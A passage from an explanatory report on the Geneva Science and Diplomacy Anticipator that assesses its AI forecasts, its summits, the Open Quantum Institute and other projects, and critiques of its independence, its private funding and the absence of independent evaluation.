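On that measure, models have improved a lot and fairly steadily, and they are still descendants of the language models that GESDA's experts doubted. But METR's clearest results are for tasks with checkable answers. When the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the important findings. The doubts in the Radar about robustness and judgement may therefore still be justified, even though performance improved much more than its text suggested.

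Other forecasts are too loose to be proved wrong. GESDA's *Alternative AI*, a brief that appears to come from the 2024 edition, says in its five-year forecast that if larger models keep getting better, other approaches will become "intellectual backwaters", and if they don't, hybrid systems will probably lead. Its ten-year forecast again allows for both outcomes. Deep learning is clearly ahead so far, but neither outcome would have contradicted the forecast. The brief calls five-year predictions about AI "inherently unreliable", yet its 25-year forecast says without a similar warning that deep learning will still dominate.

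The forecasts in these later briefs cannot be late yet, because the earliest falls due in about 2029. GESDA's caution is not unusual, since few people in 2025 expected the proofs of 2026. Michael Hengartner, who chairs the body that oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology and advised on the first Radar, said at the launch that it offered "potential scenarios" and not predictions. By that standard, the Radar's possibilities only have to include roughly what happens. They did include autonomous research, but 25 years away, so a diplomat reading the Radar would have seen no reason to hurry. GESDA's leaders have admitted to being surprised, writing in *A Letter from the Chairmen* that "even we could not have foreseen" the speed of change.

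Expert consultation is probably better suited to slower fields. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double more than 16 times in five years, so the Radar's shortest forecast period of five years is too long to be much use for AI. Probability forecasts for one and two years ahead, publicly scored afterwards, would be more useful to governments and would let GESDA see which experts to trust. Consulting more people from AI companies would also help, though they have products to promote.

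GESDA had an independent panel review the Radar. The panel, led by Stephen Toope, the head of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, met in February 2026 to consider, among other things, how well the Radar's method identifies breakthroughs and how quickly it can take in new ideas. The panel made recommendations, but the GESDA page about the review does not list them.

### The 2026 summit and the Geneva AI summit of 2027

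AI had a much larger place at GESDA's summit in October 2026 than at its first, in 2021, where one session was about developing "accessible" advanced AI together. The 2026 summit brought nearly 1,000 people to Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, for two days. The director general, Marilyne Andersen, said that AI would be "everywhere on the agenda", La Télé reported. The programme included the first meeting of a new network on innovation and the dual uses of AI, civilian and military. There is no public account yet of what the network did or who belongs to it.

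The summit's theme on machines covered AI, quantum technology and robotics. GESDA described machines as becoming "agents with real power over our lives" and asked what rules the world could still agree on. This question about control is blunter than any in the Radar's AI brief.

Andersen linked the programme to the intergovernmental AI summit that the Swiss government will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The first summit in the series was held in Britain in 2023, and the most recent was held in New Delhi in February 2026. The Federal Council has set the framework for the Geneva meeting. There is no record of a formal role for GESDA. It can introduce people to one another beforehand and supply background material, but governments will negotiate any declaration.

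## What has GESDA achieved, and what do its critics say?

GESDA has produced many reports, turned its summit into a regular event, and helped to create a quantum computing institute, a training programme and a prize competition. No government is clearly known to have changed a law, a budget or a negotiating position because of its work.

GESDA mostly counts outputs, and sometimes inputs. The first of the six main results in its *2024 Tätigkeitsbericht* (2025), the German version of its activity report, is that 2,100 scientists helped to prepare the Radar. GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report* records 90 speakers, over 40 public sessions and 238 press articles. But about two-thirds of the coverage came from interest in one speaker, Güler Sabancı, mainly in the Turkish media. The 42 videos of the summit drew 5,994 views, about 140 each. These statistics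 are ordinary for a conference organiser but are weak evidence of an effect on diplomacy.

### The Open Quantum Institute

GESDA's most substantial result is the Open Quantum Institute (OQI), which tries to give more countries access to quantum computers and to find uses for them that serve the UN's development goals. Quantum computers exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales, and for some calculations they could be far faster than ordinary computers, but they are expensive and few countries have them.

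The first Radar, in October 2021, included quantum technology among its subjects. A year later GESDA presented its plan for an institute in Geneva, and Cassis spoke at the launch in October 2023. About 180 experts had worked on the project with GESDA by the time it moved to CERN, according to CERN (2024). GESDA formally handed it over on 5 March 2024 (*Open Quantum Institute operations kick off at CERN*, GESDA, 2024). The project went from a forecast to a working institution in less than two and a half years, which is quick for international cooperation.

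CERN agreed to host the institute for a pilot phase from 2024 to 2026 and to support three or four projects. UBS is the main backer. GESDA raises money, advises on diplomacy and still has a say in how the institute is run.

The institute has since produced a report on quantum diplomacy, which several intergovernmental organisations co-signed. It calls for action on unequal access and security threats. In December 2025 the company Qilimanjaro agreed to give the institute cloud access to its quantum computing platform, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Computing Milestone*. GESDA and Google's quantum division also fund a related three-year competition for algorithms that could solve practical problems. The prize organisation XPRIZE runs the competition, and the organisers announced 20 semi-finalists at the 2025 summit.

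None of this work has yet solved a problem with a quantum computer, and it would be unfair to expect that so soon, since the Radar put real-world uses up to ten years away. The pilot could show whether poorer countries want access to quantum computers and can use it. Participants at the 2025 summit pointed to a more basic obstacle: one person in three has never been online.

GESDA has come closest to influencing states through the Global Quantum Initiative, which UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, unveiled at the same summit. GESDA is a founding partner of the initiative, a three-year, non-binding consultation meant to lead to a global agenda for quantum technology. This roughly follows the path GESDA's framework describes, from a small coalition to the UN system. But UNESCO was already leading the UN's international year of quantum science in 2025, so it might well have started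 the consultation without GESDA.

The Swiss government wanted work on new subjects to be based in Geneva, and the result is mixed. The institute is at CERN, on the edge of the city, but an agency based in Paris is responsible for the wider consultation.

GESDA's *The Open Quantum Institute* gives 2026 as the last year of the institute's pilot phase, but what will follow is unclear. A long-term commitment from CERN, or from governments other than Switzerland's, would be better evidence of success than anything the institute has published.

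### The Security Council, the curriculum and brain–computer interfaces

GESDA also had a part in Switzerland's presidency of the UN Security Council in October 2024, with a follow-up planned for December 2025. The Council, the UN's most powerful body, was an unusually important audience for a small foundation. It is unclear how much GESDA influenced what the Council did.

GESDA announced plans for a science diplomacy curriculum and the quantum institute in October 2022. The leadership curriculum took longer to set up than the institute and began in 2024. The programme was still on GESDA's website in September 2026. Training may be GESDA's most useful work, because officials who learn to use forecasts can apply the skill to subjects GESDA never covered. It is also the hardest to assess, because the benefit would appear years later in decisions with many other causes.

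The brain–computer interface coalition is newer, although GESDA has followed the field since 2021. The technology can help people with paralysis, epilepsy or severe depression. In October 2025 GESDA's vice-president, Patrick Aebischer, said it was "mature enough that we are ready to engage", according to the organisation's *5th Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit concludes three days*. GESDA then began to assemble foundations, banks, hospitals and companies in what it calls the BCI Futures Initiative. It has held talks with the OECD, the WHO Foundation, the Qatar Foundation, EPFL and Geneva's university hospitals, among others.

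The coalition aims to speed up beneficial uses and to develop an ethical framework, which Aebischer wanted because the devices could spread beyond medicine. These aims can conflict, for example when a safeguard delays a treatment, and GESDA has not said which would take priority. The published list of partners in the talks includes no companies or national governments. Without the firms that make the devices or the states that license them, the coalition cannot enforce any principles it writes.

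### Talk without action

Doubts that GESDA would produce much besides talk date back to its first summit, in October 2021. Swissinfo journalist Zeno Zoccatelli arrived there with climate activist Greta Thunberg's phrase "blah blah blah" in mind. His colleague Sara Ibrahim quoted him in *What I learnt from Geneva’s new international conference on science diplomacy*.

South Africa's foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, shared Zoccatelli's concern and ended the opening speeches by saying that the words now had to become deeds. He left less pessimistic than he had come, largely because the Radar gave people something concrete to discuss.

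His colleague Dorian Burkhalter made a deeper objection in the same newsletter. Science fiction has long let people imagine futures they might want to avoid, he wrote, yet "we did not prevent the negative impacts of artificial intelligence". He added that current crises take up most of diplomats' attention. On this view, governments mainly lack the time or the will to act on the warnings they have, and another forecast won't change that. Burkhalter nevertheless welcomed GESDA as an addition to Geneva.

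GESDA's director general, Marilyne Andersen, has since given an example that helps his case, writing in the impact report that the 2021 Radar had anticipated conversational AI a year before ChatGPT. Even if it did, there is no sign that any government prepared for chatbots because of the Radar.

At the launch, Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press asked whether such a small staff could achieve such large ambitions. According to GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2021 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the foundation's president, replied that thousands of volunteers in science and diplomacy did the real work. He wanted GESDA to stay small because, he said, volunteers would lose interest if they felt they were working for an institution, a company or a government. This is a fair answer about the Radar, which scientists can write in their spare time, but it is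 less convincing about follow-up, because somebody has to keep pressing ministries after the summit.

The quantum institute, which did not exist when Zoccatelli was writing, is the best reply to the charge of empty talk. Some diplomats have also offered testimony. Paul Bekkers, then the Dutch ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that many of his peers had no scientific background but needed to understand what was coming. His remark appeared in The Geneva Observer's *The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is putting science on* (2022), which GESDA reposted on its own site. Such learning is a real benefit, though Bekkers did not name a decision that had changed.

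By January 2026 the worry was that GESDA might be too late. In Swissinfo's *Can a science and diplomacy partnership save the world?* (2026), Andersen conceded that the gap between learning of a technology and its arrival had closed, so diplomats no longer had a "safe space" to discuss rules. She still thought it worth acting on what people knew was coming. Her concession is serious because GESDA's method depends on that gap. The gap may remain in slower fields such as brain implants, where medical trials take years.

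### Techno-optimism

The Geneva Observer, a local news site, found the first summit "overly infused with a spirit of scientific and techno-optimism". Hardly anybody there seemed to doubt that new technology meant progress. The site called the optimism understandable, because companies had just developed several Covid-19 vaccines at record speed and people were excited about the launch. It added that GESDA's founders wanted ways to agree on how to handle disruptive technologies, and possibly to limit their use.

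The excuse was reasonable in 2021, and later summits have included more scepticism. In 2025 one panel asked whether people should rewrite nature at all, and participants raised the need for consent from affected communities. A briefing on sleep research covered how advertisers might exploit devices that manipulate sleep. Closed workshops dealt with the weaponisation of new technologies, and players in one role-play had to manage a cyber crisis involving neural implants.

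GESDA has also published criticism of the rush to innovate. In *The future of research*, a report for the fifth Radar, Leonelli and Williams wrote that governments tend to favour "more" and "quick" innovation over better and fairer innovation. They also warned of "policywashing", in which rules come late and merely accommodate existing technology.

The criticism no longer fits the summit very well. It applies more to the Radar's AI brief, which contains little about risk, and to the projects. The quantum institute and the XPRIZE competition both look for good uses of a technology, but neither is responsible for deciding which uses to prevent.

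### Independence from the Swiss government

GESDA calls itself an independent foundation and an honest broker, but its original rules gave the foreign ministry considerable power over it. A ministry diagram, *Fonctionnement de la Fondation «Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator»*, shows how they worked. The board chose the topics, then a forum of international organisations and an academy of scientists helped to develop projects. The ministry had to approve these before GESDA's impact fund looked for money to carry them out.

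The ministry also named the Confederation's representative on the board and could instruct that person. It was responsible for proposing to the Federal Council that the foundation's life be extended. The Federal Council had already chosen the president and vice-president.

It is unclear whether the ministry still has to approve projects or can still instruct its representative. The Swiss Federal Council did not mention either power when it extended the foundation to 2032. The board amended the statutes a month later and may have kept, softened or dropped these rules. GESDA could settle the question by displaying the current statutes prominently on its website.

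There is no known case of the ministry blocking a project or dictating a vote. But even an unused veto can limit what staff propose, because they learn to avoid what the ministry would refuse. The arrangement is understandable from the government's side, because ministers who spend public money on a new foundation are expected to keep some control over it, and Parliament would have complained if they had not.

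The Swiss foreign ministry's backing of GESDA might matter a great deal to a government in dispute with Switzerland, but companies and universities have little reason to care about it. When a reporter asked in 2021 how the five permanent members of the Security Council had reacted to GESDA, Brabeck-Letmathe stressed its neutrality and did not describe their reactions.

The summit also gives Swiss ministers a platform. Several of the October 2022 headlines that GESDA collected were about Cassis's appeal not to ostracise Russian scientists, made when many Western institutions were cutting ties with Russia. The appeal may have been wise, but it was a political position, and the public heard it alongside news of GESDA. "Swiss-backed convener" would describe GESDA more accurately than "independent", and it need not deter governments, since many come to Geneva because Switzerland is the host.

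### Nestlé and private influence

The most hostile criticism concerned the two men at the top. Brabeck-Letmathe had run Nestlé, and Aebischer had served on the board of its health-science subsidiary. In March 2019 two Social Democratic members of parliament, Fabian Molina and Samira Marti, asked the government what GESDA was for and why people with ties to Nestlé should lead it. The exchange is described in a chronicle of Swiss politics by

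The Federal Council replied that the two men's experience and international reputation would give the foundation the global effect it needed (Gsteiger, 2025, *Staatsgeld für eine Antizipator-Stiftung*).

Molina was not satisfied, and in June he moved to strike GESDA's CHF 3 million from the budget. The National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, rejected his motion by 137 votes to 51. The newspaper NZZ thought the critics had been weakened by the appointments of the former foreign minister Micheline Calmy-Rey, herself a Social Democrat, and the epidemiologist Matthias Egger. The government had also pointed out that the federal authority for foundations would supervise GESDA.

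Campaigners went further. Public Eye (2020), a Swiss group that investigates multinational companies, attacked Cassis personally for entrusting the foundation to Nestlé figures. It linked the choice to another 2019 appointment, that of Christian Frutiger, a longtime Nestlé lobbyist, to a senior post in the Swiss development agency. Franklin Frederick, writing for the American campaign group Story of Stuff, argued that Brabeck-Letmathe had fought state regulation for most of his career, and concluded that GESDA's real purpose was to prevent rules that might limit profits.

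Frederick inferred that purpose from one man's career, and GESDA's record since then does not support the inference. Brabeck-Letmathe has complained that politicians failed to regulate the internet in time. In 2022 he asked whether it had been right to let three or four companies dominate it, and whether quantum computing should be a common good from the start. These are only statements, and GESDA has proposed few rules of any kind, but there is no evidence that it has worked against regulation.

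Unnamed sources within International Geneva told The Geneva Observer in 2021 that Brabeck-Letmathe and Aebischer were "outsiders" who did not know the place, which was almost the reverse of the campaigners' complaint. That perception slowed GESDA's efforts to win over local organisations for months, until patient diplomacy repaired relations. Burkhalter found civil society and private companies underrepresented at the first summit. Aebischer agreed about the companies and hoped to bring in more.

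Private money now seems a more important issue than Nestlé. Donors provide most of GESDA's income, and they can influence an organisation by choosing which projects to fund. Google builds quantum computers and helps to fund a competition to find uses for them. Qilimanjaro sells access to its machines and gives the institute some access for free. Both companies gain if the technology proves useful, and so may everybody else. It is much harder to think of a sponsor who would gain from an inquiry into which quantum technologies states should restrict. GESDA's public grant could pay for that kind of work.

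At the 2025 summit, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli said that private companies largely set the agenda for research because they pay for so much of it, according to the Technical University of Munich's news item *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*. This may lead companies to treat universities as a source of results to exploit, and universities to treat companies as a source of cash. She wanted governments to help scientists and the public gain more say over what research is for. Leonelli was talking about science in general, not attacking GESDA, which had commissioned her report with Williams and had her speak at the summit. But her reasoning applies to any body that relies on donors, including GESDA.

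### The lack of independent evaluation

Almost everything known about GESDA's results comes from GESDA, its partners or the governments that founded it. The Federal Council, one of those founders, declared the pilot phase a success in 2022. Press coverage has been friendly. An agency that GESDA hired in 2021 rated 455 of 509 articles about the first summit as positive and eight as controversial. No press investigation of GESDA's results or academic study of its effect on governments has come to light.

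The panel that reviewed the Radar in 2025 and 2026 had only limited independence from the foundation. GESDA describes the panel's chairman, Stephen Toope, as a longstanding partner. Magdalena Skipper, a member of GESDA's board, and Michael Hengartner, who chairs its Academic Forum, were among those who joined him at a review workshop during the 2025 summit. They know the Radar well and may have been frank about its faults, but they were reviewing an organisation to which they belonged. The panel assessed the Radar itself and not whether diplomats had acted on it.

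The Swiss Federal Audit Office could evaluate GESDA. It has already examined the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, another foundation that also depends on federal money. It found that less than a third of the Swiss contribution could be traced directly to projects, and told the foreign ministry to supervise the centre more closely. No comparable audit of GESDA has turned up. The government's 2027 review of GESDA's funding would be a good occasion for one. The auditors could ask diplomats who attended the summits what they did differently afterwards, and ask the UN bodies that work with the quantum institute what they would have done without it.
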